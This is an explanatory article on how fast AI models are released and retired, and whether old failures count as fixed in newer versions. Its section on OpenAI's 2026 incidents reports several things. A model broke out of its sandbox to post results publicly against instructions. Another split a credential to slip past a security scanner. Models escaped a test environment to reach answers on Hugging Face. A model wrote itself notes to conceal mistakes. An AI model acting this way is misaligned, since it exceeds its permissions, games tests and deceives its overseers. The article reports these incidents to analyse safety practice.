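# Rapid AI model turnover and the claim that failures are fixed in the next version

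## How AI models are released, changed and withdrawn

A large language model is a computer program that produces text using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on data. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run their most capable models on their own servers. People use these models through consumer products such as ChatGPT, or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. The developer therefore decides which version of a model people can use, when a newer one replaces it and when the old one stops working.

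Developers now release new versions of AI models every few months. When someone reports that a model gave dangerous advice or invented a source, people often reply that the model is an older one and that the developer has fixed the problem in the next version. Whether that reply is sound depends partly on how developers replace one version with the next in practice, and partly on what "fixed" means.

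### One model from release to retirement

OpenAI released GPT-5 and two smaller variants on 7 August 2025, according to its API *Changelog*. Developers could request the model under two names. The name gpt-5-2025-08-07 permanently identifies a snapshot, which is one fixed version of the model. The name gpt-5 is an alias, which OpenAI points to newer snapshots over time. Developers use the snapshot if they want the model to stay the same, and the alias if they want improvements without changing their code.

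The model behind an alias can change often. OpenAI uses the alias chat-latest for whichever model ChatGPT currently runs, and logged five new snapshots under that name between 5 May and 7 October 2026. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of how providers disclose changes, reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered a model called deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has used that name for several versions. A report that deepseek-chat failed therefore identifies the version only if it also gives the date.

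GPT-5 had two successors in little more than four months, GPT-5.1 on 13 November 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December. By default, GPT-5 did a medium amount of intermediate reasoning before it answered, while GPT-5.1 did none. A developer who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 by changing only the model name would have seen differences in behaviour that came from the default setting as well as from the model.

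OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, 190 days after its release and on the same day as the older GPT-4o. Customers on the Enterprise plan kept GPT-5 for six more days, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. OpenAI moved existing conversations to newer models, so a user who reopened a chat in which the old model had made a mistake would continue it with a different one.

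Withdrawal was slower in the API. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced the deprecation of GPT-5 (notice that a provider will withdraw a model) and set its retirement (the withdrawal itself, which OpenAI calls "shutdown") for 11 December 2026. That date still stood on 1 December, when TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), a guide for developers, warned that requests for the model would return errors once it was shut down. The shutdown applies to both the alias and the snapshot. Some customers may be able to pay OpenAI for dedicated capacity and keep a model running after its shutdown date.

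The recommended replacement for GPT-5 changed during the notice period. A reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Clarification needed* gave it as GPT-5.5. By mid-November OpenAI recommended GPT-6.1 Sol, and by 1 December it recommended GPT-6.2 Sol. For a customer who stayed with GPT-5 to the end, "the next version" could have meant either GPT-5.1, which was released next, or one of several later models.

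### What can change under an unchanged name

A snapshot fixes the model, but a user never meets the model alone. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish three layers at which a deployed system can change:

- The model layer consists of the weights. A developer changes them by further training, by distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or by quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which makes the model cheaper to run).
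- The system layer surrounds the weights. It includes the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation, the filters that block certain requests or answers, the tools the model can use, and the routing rules that decide which model handles a request.
- The surface layer is the product in which a person meets the system. The same model may behave differently in a chatbot and through the API, and a provider may substitute one model for another in the middle of a session.

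A change at any of these layers can cause a failure or make one disappear. Abraham and Bucknall call a change a "silent update" if it materially affects how a deployed system behaves and the provider does not publicly disclose it. An undisclosed change to a safety filter counts, even if the weights stay the same. Other researchers have looked for such changes from outside by repeatedly testing commercial models.

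OpenAI also disclosed some changes of this kind in its log. On 3 February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by reworking the software that runs it, and said the weights had not changed. On 13 March, eight days after releasing GPT-5.4, it updated the component that converts images into a form the model can process, and told developers that some uses might now give better results. The name gpt-5.4 stayed the same. Someone who tested the model on images in its first week and someone who repeated the test two weeks later could both have correctly reported different results.

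### Notice periods and the reasons for withdrawal

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. It gave 60 to 62 days in the four rounds of deprecations in 2026 for which it set a retirement date; a year earlier, it had given users of Claude Opus 3 a little over six months. Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it operates. Amazon and Google also sell access to Claude models and set their own schedules, so a model retired on one platform may still be available on another.

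Google retires the same model differently on its two platforms. Google Cloud lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 17 June 2025, for retirement no earlier than 16 October 2026, and requests for a retired model there typically return an error. On the separate Gemini API, Google marked the model as deprecated on 2 November 2026 and set its shutdown for 1 December. TecAdmin's *Gemini 2.5 Pro & Flash Shutdown on 1 Dec 2026* (2026) reported that from that date Google planned to send requests for gemini-2.5-pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model from a lighter product line. This is more convenient for customers, but anyone who repeated an old test under the old name would get an answer from a different model, with no error to show that the original had gone.

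Companies withdraw models mainly because computing capacity is limited. Anthropic has written that it would ideally keep every model available, but that the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves. OpenAI gave a similar reason in November 2026, when it announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, 167 days after its release. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that it would generally retire models "two generations back" to free computing power for newer ones. Releasing new models therefore leads companies to withdraw old ones. Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models has drawbacks, including that researchers lose access to models they need for continuing and comparative studies, and it has committed to preserving the weights of retired models.

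### The pace in numbers

The table lists the main releases in OpenAI's GPT series since GPT-5 by the date each model reached the API. The dates up to GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's log. The last date, from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), is for the model that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model.

| Model | Release | Days since the previous release |
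|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 98 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | 76 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 75 |

Releases in the table did not clearly accelerate. The five intervals since GPT-5.2 average 68 days, compared with 67 for the whole series. The table leaves out smaller and specialised models, and a customer who used those saw faster turnover. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

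The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks. The count runs to roughly the start of July 2026, when Epoch AI announced the finding in *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The count measures competition between companies, and a model that loses first place does not go out of use.

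Developers take much longer to withdraw a model than to replace it. If OpenAI keeps to its withdrawal date, GPT-5 will have been available through the API for 491 days, and will have had a successor for 393 of them. For those thirteen months or so, paying customers can still build GPT-5 into their products, so the reply "that was an older model" does not by itself establish that the model is out of service.

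Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, searched the abstracts of biomedical papers for named language models and compared publication dates with the providers' retirement dates. They collected 8,931 mentions of the 50 most frequently used models, in 5,242 papers. They counted 42% of the mentions as at risk, meaning that the provider had already retired the model when the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Only 3% of mentions were of models already retired, so in most cases readers could still use the model when the paper appeared. GPT-5 appeared in 182 papers, all of which count as at risk because GPT-5 is available in the API for less than two years in total. Even if a study of GPT-5 had been published on the day of the model's release, readers could not check it through the ordinary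 API two years later.

### Trigger, patch and root cause

How much it matters that a model is available only briefly depends on what people need to find out in that time. Stopping a failure is different from explaining it. Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to calculate drug doses from body weight. A nurse enters a weight with a decimal comma, as 72,5 kg, and the assistant reads it as 725 kg and returns a dose ten times too high.

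The nurse's entry is the trigger, the event that set off this failure. The developer quickly adds a filter that rejects any weight above 300 kg, and the same entry now produces a warning. The filter is a patch, a change that stops the observed failure without establishing its root cause. Some weeks later, an engineer discovers that the software that prepared the training data had deleted commas from numbers, so the model never learned what a decimal comma means. The deletion is the root cause, the condition whose removal would prevent this kind of failure.

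The clinic remains exposed until someone removes the fault. If another nurse enters a baby's weight as 7,5 kg, the assistant treats it as 75 kg, the filter accepts the figure because many adults weigh that much, and the dose is again ten times too high. A new model may have the same fault if the developer trains it on the same data, even if it performs much better at everything else.

Patching first was still the right choice in this example, because the patch prevented some of the harm and took effect at once, whereas retraining takes time. But the developer would be wrong to conclude that the problem is fixed just because the original complaint has stopped.

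It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a fix removed the root cause of a fault or only patched it. Six months after the image fix in GPT-5.4, OpenAI fixed another image-processing fault, which had degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It had released both models three days earlier, and it advised developers to rerun their evaluations. In its log, OpenAI gave no cause for either fault and drew no connection between them. They may have been unrelated errors in different code, or the first fix may have left in place a weakness that led to the second fault. As far as the log shows, both fixes worked, which is consistent with either explanation.

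### Three claims in "fixed in the next version"

When people say a failure has been fixed in the next version, they may mean that it no longer occurs, that its cause is gone, or that there is nothing left to learn from it. Each claim needs its own evidence, but people often switch between them without noticing.

The easiest claim to check is that the failure no longer occurs. Anyone with the original input and access to the successor can repeat the test. They should run it several times, because a model can give different answers to the same request, and should also try close variants. In the clinic, testing only 72,5 kg after the patch would miss the failure at 7,5 kg. The tester also has to know which model is answering, and an alias or automatic reroute can hide this.

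A model can pass such a test with the fault still in place, because a filter, a new default setting or a reworded system prompt could produce the same result. Showing that the cause is gone requires identifying it and showing that the change acted on it, and for a commercial model the developer usually has the necessary records. A developer might also remove the fault unknowingly while rewriting the data-preparation software for an unrelated reason. The claim that the cause is gone would then be true, but nobody would have the evidence to make it, and nothing would prevent a later rewrite from bringing the fault back.

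A developer who has found the deleted commas, restored them and retrained the model may still have more to learn. Other models trained on the same data may have the same fault. Some patients may have received wrong doses from the old version, and the clinic needs to know which ones. The developer may also not know why the tests before release contained no decimal commas, or whether the tests for the next release contain any. Testing the new model's dose calculations would not answer these questions. The claim that nothing remains to be learned is reasonable if someone has already worked through such questions, or if the failure was too minor to justify the effort.

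## The view that failures of replaced models are out of date

The obsolescence argument is that once a developer has replaced a model, the old model's failures are no reason for concern about the current one. A person can make this argument knowing only which model produced a failure. Journalists, academics and developers have all used versions of it, and two of the clearest examples were responses to a February 2026 study of medical advice.

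### The Oxford study and the replies to it

Andrew Bean, Adam Mahdi and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help members of the public decide what to do about symptoms. According to 404 Media's *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*, they recruited 1,298 people in the UK. They randomly assigned some to use one of three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) and the rest to a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home, mainly Google.

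Each participant received a scenario written by doctors. In one, described in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends. Participants had to identify what might be wrong and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital.

When the researchers typed in the full scenarios themselves, the models identified the condition 94% of the time, but people using the same models did so about 34% of the time, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. These participants chose the right next step less than half the time, no better than the control group. Judging urgency was difficult even for the models alone, which chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases, according to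 the news digest Particle's *Studies Find AI Chatbots Don't Improve Patient Decisions*.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, objected that the study covered only those three models. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* reported his objection and added that OpenAI had since moved ChatGPT to GPT-5.2. An OpenAI spokesperson said that ChatGPT's current models were significantly better at health questions than the one in the study, which the company had phased out. The spokesperson cited internal data showing that many newer models were far less likely to invent facts or to make errors in potentially urgent situations.

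The study came out on 9 February, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. GPT-4o was already old by then, but OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT for another four days.

### The argument in steps

The argument behind these replies has three premises:

1. The study tested a model that its developer has since replaced.
2. The newer models are much better at the task in question.
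3. People now use the newer models.

The conclusion is that the failure is no reason for concern about the models people use now. As Axios paraphrased his objection, Roose asserted only the first premise, and he may not accept the conclusion. OpenAI's spokesperson asserted all three premises and left readers to draw the conclusion.

Developers sometimes state only the first premise of this argument. In one study, most chatbots helped a user plan a violent attack. Google and OpenAI responded that they had introduced new models since the study, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Meta said it had taken steps to fix the issue, which is easier to test because it is a claim about the failure itself.

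Researchers have come to expect the reply that their findings are out of date. Mark Finlayson, a computer scientist at Florida International University, told Axios that new findings can have "a very short shelf life", because someone may release a system the following week that outperforms or invalidates the result. If the newer system only does better, the result is still true of the older one.

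The physician Vinay Prasad has made the strongest form of the argument. Prasad (2026) called a comparison of medical chatbots "already obsolete" when it appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, because its most recent tests dated from February. He concluded that academic medicine is too slow to study such products and that its results are useless by the time they appear. If results become useless within four months, hardly any peer-reviewed study of a commercial model could be useful.

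The computer scientist Ehud Reiter accepts part of this view. In *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, he asks why anyone should care whether one obsolete model beats another. He reports that the Oxford participants' success rate at identifying a relevant condition was 42–54% with GPT-4o, 39–50% with Llama 3, 34–40% with Command R+ and 55–67% in the control group. These figures are higher than those in the press, so they probably measure something slightly different. GPT-4o's lead over Command R+ does not interest him, because their successors may compare differently. He is more interested that users of all three models did worse than the control group, and most interested that all three models did much better without a human user. He argues that a problem shared by several models may reflect a limit of the technology at that time. He also insists that anyone who says a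 newer model does much better must provide solid experimental data.

The first premise is usually easy to check. Most disagreement is about the second, especially whether the newer models are better in the respect that matters. The third is often only partly true, since customers can keep using a replaced model through the API for a year or more.

### How old the tested models are

Critics can respond to most published studies by pointing out that the models tested are old. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), Carlo Iacono of Charles Sturt University in Australia examined 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026 and tested at least one named model. The newest model in each study had been released a median of 281 days before the study appeared. At the pace of OpenAI's main releases since GPT-5, that is enough time for about four successors.

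The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints (papers posted online before peer review). The remaining record was a laboratory report. Preprints can also rely on old models. In three that appeared on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old.

In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one of the tested model families already had a public successor. Only three clearly reran some or all of their tests on a successor, and one more added a newer model as a late check. So even when a critic is right that a model is old, the study rarely contains evidence on whether the newer one has the same fault.

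Iacono chose the 40 studies himself to cover a wide range of subjects, using GPT-5.6 to help find candidates, and coded them alone. His figures cannot show how common the problem is across the field. All 40 studies tested an OpenAI model, which may reflect how he searched. He also counted a model as superseded whenever a successor existed, whether or not the older model was still available or the successor performed better.

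Larger audits also find a lag. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf et al., 2026) reports that the models studied in medical papers have been getting older at the time of publication. For *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers across five fields. They compared the models in each paper with the strongest model available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it grew by about four points a year. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not say when the tests took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the gap was 3.52 points.

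Faster publication would not remove this gap, because it already exists on the day of testing. Researchers often test a cheaper or older model than the best one available, perhaps because of cost or access. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. The obsolescence argument is a fair objection to such abstracts, but it is much weaker against a paper that specifies which model failed, when and with what settings. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the studies, and they caution that testing a model further behind the frontier does not in itself make a finding less true.

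### What improves between versions

Developers report large gains from one version to the next. According to OpenAI figures cited by Iacono, GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions that required a web search, and GPT-5.6 scored 11 points higher than GPT-5.5 on HealthBench Professional, a test of medical answers. Iacono warns that the prompts, tools and testing software differed between such comparisons, so the models may not account for all of the gain.

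Owen Quinn, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and co-authors tested the second premise more directly. They took 50 widely cited traits of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards. Nearly half the traits had mostly disappeared in the newer models, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. The newest models almost never invented academic references, which had been one of the best-known failures.

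This is good evidence that old failures often go away, though the analysis is a blog post that was not peer reviewed. It is weaker evidence that they go away in the next version. The traits lasted on average about 16 months after researchers first described them, which is about seven releases at OpenAI's recent pace. Three traits became stronger, including a tendency to approve of whatever the user prefers. Developers are also most likely to know about and work on widely cited traits, so less noticed failures may last longer.

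The third premise can be false even when the second is true. Maxim Topaz, who studies medical AI at Columbia University, pointed out that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

Whether a newer model has the same fault depends partly on what the developer changed. In September 2024 a paper in *Nature* reported that larger language models had become less reliable in some ways. The journal had received the paper in June 2023, and OpenAI released several models before it was published. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), the researcher Pablo Haya Coll thought that the findings probably still applied to GPT-4o, because OpenAI had built it in much the same way as the models in the paper. He thought o1 was different,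 because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering. He tried some of the paper's prompts on a preview version of o1 and saw a clear improvement. His test was informal, but his reasoning is better than counting how many models have been released since, because he linked a specific change to a specific failure.

A better overall score can also hide a fault that has barely changed. Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business research papers. In mid-2024 GPT-3.5 answered correctly 76.5% of the time, and a year later GPT-5 mini reached 80%, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT*. But when the research did not support the hypothesis, GPT-3.5 was correct only 13.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini only 16.4%.

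Those figures imply that the research supported at least 76% of the hypotheses, so a program that always answered "yes" would have done almost as well as GPT-5 mini. Both models had the same bias towards agreeing with the statements they were given. GPT-5 mini is one of OpenAI's smaller models, and a stronger one might have done better. But Washington State University's *AI gets a D* explains that the researchers deliberately tested free, commonly available tools.

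### METR's experiments with software developers

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems, repeated one of its experiments with newer tools, as few of the researchers in Iacono's sample did. The original trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), studied 16 programmers working on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a random draw decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

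The programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Becker and colleagues warned that future models might well speed up programmers in the same setting.

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together contributed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the returning programmers' time by 18% (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers' time by 4% (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

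METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and others declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believes AI probably helps programmers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

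The two experiments partly support the obsolescence argument, because by 2026 METR no longer considered its estimate that AI slows experienced programmers by 19% to be current. But it needed a second experiment to reach that judgement, and even then it could not say how much the effect had changed.

The first trial's finding that programmers were wrong about whether AI had helped them has lasted longer, and METR still takes it into account when interpreting newer data. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group for the change in the value of their work, and METR suspects this is because they had the earlier finding in mind. That finding is a reason to be cautious about self-reports, although it cannot show how far people misjudge the newer tools.

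### Which findings age

Iacono proposes sorting a study's claims into four kinds, according to how much each depends on the model being current. He presents the scheme as a reporting aid that has not yet been validated. The Oxford study contains examples of all four kinds.

| Kind of claim | How Iacono expects it to age | Example from the Oxford study |
|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | Quickly, after a major successor | The models alone chose the right next step in 56% of cases |
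| Behaviour of the deployed product | Quickly, when the product or its settings change | How often the chatbot asked a follow-up question |
| Error patterns and mechanisms | Variably; a pattern may persist when the score changes | Small differences in wording changed the advice |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often more slowly, but still dependent on the model | People left out symptoms that mattered |

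The classification explains why people who agree on the facts can disagree about whether a study is out of date. Prasad was writing about accuracy scores, which belong in the first row, while Reiter cares most about problems that several models share, which belong mainly in the third.

*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) treats extending a result to another system or a later period as an inference that needs its own evidence. That evidence may support the extension, count against it or leave it unresolved. Neither the Oxford results for GPT-4o nor the release of GPT-5.2 shows whether GPT-5.2 has the same faults. If nobody has tested the newer model, the question is open, which is still a reason for some concern when it involves medical advice.

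### Would a stronger model have helped the participants?

In the Oxford study, the models alone identified the condition 94% of the time, while people using them scored about 60 percentage points lower. A perfect model would have gained only six points on that measure, so lack of medical knowledge was not the main obstacle. Better scores on medical tests therefore cannot show that the gap between the models alone and people using them has closed.

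About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what participants typed. One person reported severe stomach pains that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had left out details of the pain's severity, location and frequency that would probably have pointed to gallstones. A new model might still prevent some of these mistakes by asking for the missing details. Doctors ask questions when patients leave things out, and Bean argued that chatbots should do the same.

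According to OpenAI, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as it did with the older model. This is the most relevant part of its reply because it concerns the fault the researchers found. But if the older model very rarely asked questions, most conversations could still have none after a sixfold increase, and the questions ChatGPT does ask may not be the right ones. The figure also comes from OpenAI itself. Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, told Axios that the only checks on the development of AI systems are inside the companies, and argued that this makes peer-reviewed studies necessary.

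Two participants with the same headache scenario show how a stronger model might help. Both told GPT-4o that they had a terrible headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. It told the first to rest in a dark room and the second, who had added that the headache came on suddenly, to go to the emergency room. GPT-4o treated the sudden onset as a sign of a possible brain haemorrhage. A better model might have asked the first person how the headache began, or recognised that the other symptoms were serious enough without that detail. Either would be an improvement in the model, even though the problem arose in a conversation with a person.

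Other parts of the problem seem less likely to disappear. Participants often received good and bad suggestions in the same answer and could not tell them apart. A more accurate model would make fewer bad suggestions, but people might find the remaining ones harder to spot. Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, thought the models judged urgency poorly because developers train them mostly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the practical decision-making that doctors learn from experience. If she is right, a successor trained on the same kind of material could have the same weakness.

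The obsolescence argument therefore holds for some of the Oxford findings. The ranking of the three models is of little use now, and the accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. It is reasonable to expect newer models to handle conversations with patients better too, but OpenAI's figures describe what the models do, while the Oxford researchers measured what people decided afterwards. Testing a chatbot without real users greatly overstated how well people would do with it, and this finding about method depends least on the model. It is a reason not to accept a better test score as proof that the newer models have solved the problem.

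The best way to find out would be to repeat the trial with a current model, new participants and a control group. The results would appear about 13 months after the release of the newest model in the trial, based on Iacono's median for journal articles, and critics could then make the same objection again. Iacono suggests a smaller check: researchers choose a few important or borderline cases in advance and rerun only those on the successor. For the Oxford study, these could include the headache and gallstone scenarios. Real people would still have to type the messages, because the models had few problems identifying the conditions on their own.

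## The view that frequent releases speed up learning

Defenders of frequent releases can accept that a newer model may have the same fault as an older one, but they argue that developers find and correct faults sooner if they keep putting new versions into use. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, counts it among the company's most consequential choices. He has written that it was contentious at first but became an industry norm, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman on OpenAI a decade after its launch*.

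### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI gives the main statement of this reasoning in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025). The document considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task at least as well as a person, might arrive. If AGI comes as a sudden leap, developers can learn little from today's systems and should treat them with more caution than their abilities seem to call for. OpenAI says it took this approach with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first withheld. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, in which case the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

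Much of the case for frequent releases is that tests written before release miss problems, because users do things that nobody thought to test. OpenAI therefore argues that it must try its systems in the real world as well as in the laboratory, and that what it learns from real-world use guides the next generation of safety measures. In an earlier statement, *Our approach to AI safety*, the company credited such use with helping it write more nuanced rules about harmful behaviour. It also argued that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI, which is a reason for gradual release even if developers learn nothing from it.

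Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who worked on the GPT-2 release, disputed the company's account of it. He said OpenAI had published the model in stages and shared lessons at each one, which he considered iterative deployment already, as Torbet reported in *OpenAI showing a ‘very dangerous mentality’ regarding safety, expert warns*. He also thought the new post put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns, so that OpenAI would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Fortune (2025) reported the same criticism.

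If Brundage is right about GPT-2, a developer can practise iterative deployment by slowly releasing one model to more and more users. The benefits of this approach do not show that the developer would learn more by releasing new models more often.

### What OpenAI changed after the incidents of 2026

OpenAI restated its case on 20 July 2026, after problems with an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use exposed failures that the company's existing tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the task's own instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted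 environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results publicly.

In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model got past the scanner by splitting the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembling them later.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had noticed that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and can pause a session, and it gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low severity. One of these, a command that would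 have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, did no damage because it timed out.

This is good evidence that use exposes failures that tests miss. It is much weaker evidence for frequent public releases, because the public never had access to the model. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* pointed out that the same was true of a more serious incident OpenAI disclosed a day later. During a test of hacking ability, OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. A public release would have come too late to give warning of this behaviour.

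Altman later called the Hugging Face incident the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. In September he said AI companies had designed their older safety policies when the main worry was what would happen after they released a finished model, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*. The UK's AI Security Institute also wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks emerge earlier, during development.

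OpenAI has since moved more of its safety work ahead of release. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by rewarding a model for good results). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews between successive stages, from research to employee use to public release. The company acknowledged there that its new requirements slow releases, and it has also paused some training. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds.

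OpenAI still learns from use, but it now holds that a developer should first learn as much as it can from restricted use, and should accept fewer releases if safety requires it.

### Ten changes at once, or one at a time

A separate argument for frequent releases comes from ordinary software engineering. Suppose a company makes ten changes to a program over ten weeks and ships them together, and a new fault appears the next day. The cause could be any one of the ten changes or an interaction between two of them, which adds 45 possible pairs.

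If the company had shipped one change a week, and the fault had appeared just after the fourth release, engineers would suspect the fourth change first. They could undo it and see whether the fault went away. They would still remember why they had made the change.

The advantage is smaller if engineers can undo the ten changes separately. They can remove five, check whether the fault remains, and keep halving the list. This finds a single faulty change in at most four rounds, provided the fault appears whenever that change is present.

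Faults in AI models often appear only occasionally. Suppose a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, and the company ships a change after every 1,000 conversations. There is about a 90% chance that the fault will not appear before the next change. On average it would first appear after 10,000 conversations, by which time the company would have shipped about ten changes and would again have about ten possible causes to check. If the company instead waited for 30,000 conversations after each change, it would miss the fault only about 5% of the time. Very frequent releases can therefore undo the advantage of small releases when faults are rare.

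### Whether a new model is a small change

The ten-change example assumes that each version differs from the last by a few known changes. Many updates to AI products meet this condition. If a provider rewords a system prompt or adjusts a filter and changes nothing else, it can reverse the change and test again.

When a developer trains a new model, it may change the training data, the rewards and the size of the model, and training then adjusts the weights throughout. Even with a complete list of these changes, the developer cannot undo one of them in the finished model. It would have to train another model without that change, which is expensive for a large model. A single change can also affect many kinds of behaviour, including some that the developer did not mean to alter.

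OpenAI's own argument relies on models becoming more useful gradually, as the company expects, which would give people time to adapt. But a model can be only slightly more capable than the last one and still come from a very different training process. In that case, knowing that the improvement was small would do little to narrow down the cause of a new fault.

OpenAI concedes part of this. It wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. For example, the persistence of the model that escaped its sandbox led to failures that the company had not seen in models that gave up sooner. According to Mint, Altman has also said that improvements between successive models are getting faster, which makes it harder to defend the assumption that each step is small.

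Developers can still recover some of the advantage by training small experimental models that differ in one respect, or by comparing copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Both methods may help trace a fault, but neither depends on how often the developer releases models to the public.

A new release can also correct a fault in the previous one without anyone tracing the cause. GPT-5.6 Sol writes summaries that it uses to continue long pieces of work, and OpenAI found that these sometimes included instructions to itself to conceal mistakes. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored during GPT-5.6 Sol's training, and in 0.27% during the training of GPT-6 Astra, the next main release. This is an eightfold fall, but the figures alone do not show which change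 was responsible, or whether the tasks in the two training runs were equally likely to provoke the behaviour.

### Firefox's move to rapid releases

The web browser Firefox is one of the best-studied cases of faster software releases. In 2011 its developer, Mozilla, began releasing a major version every six weeks instead of every year or more. Mozilla argued at the time that small, frequent releases improve quality and bring new features to users sooner.

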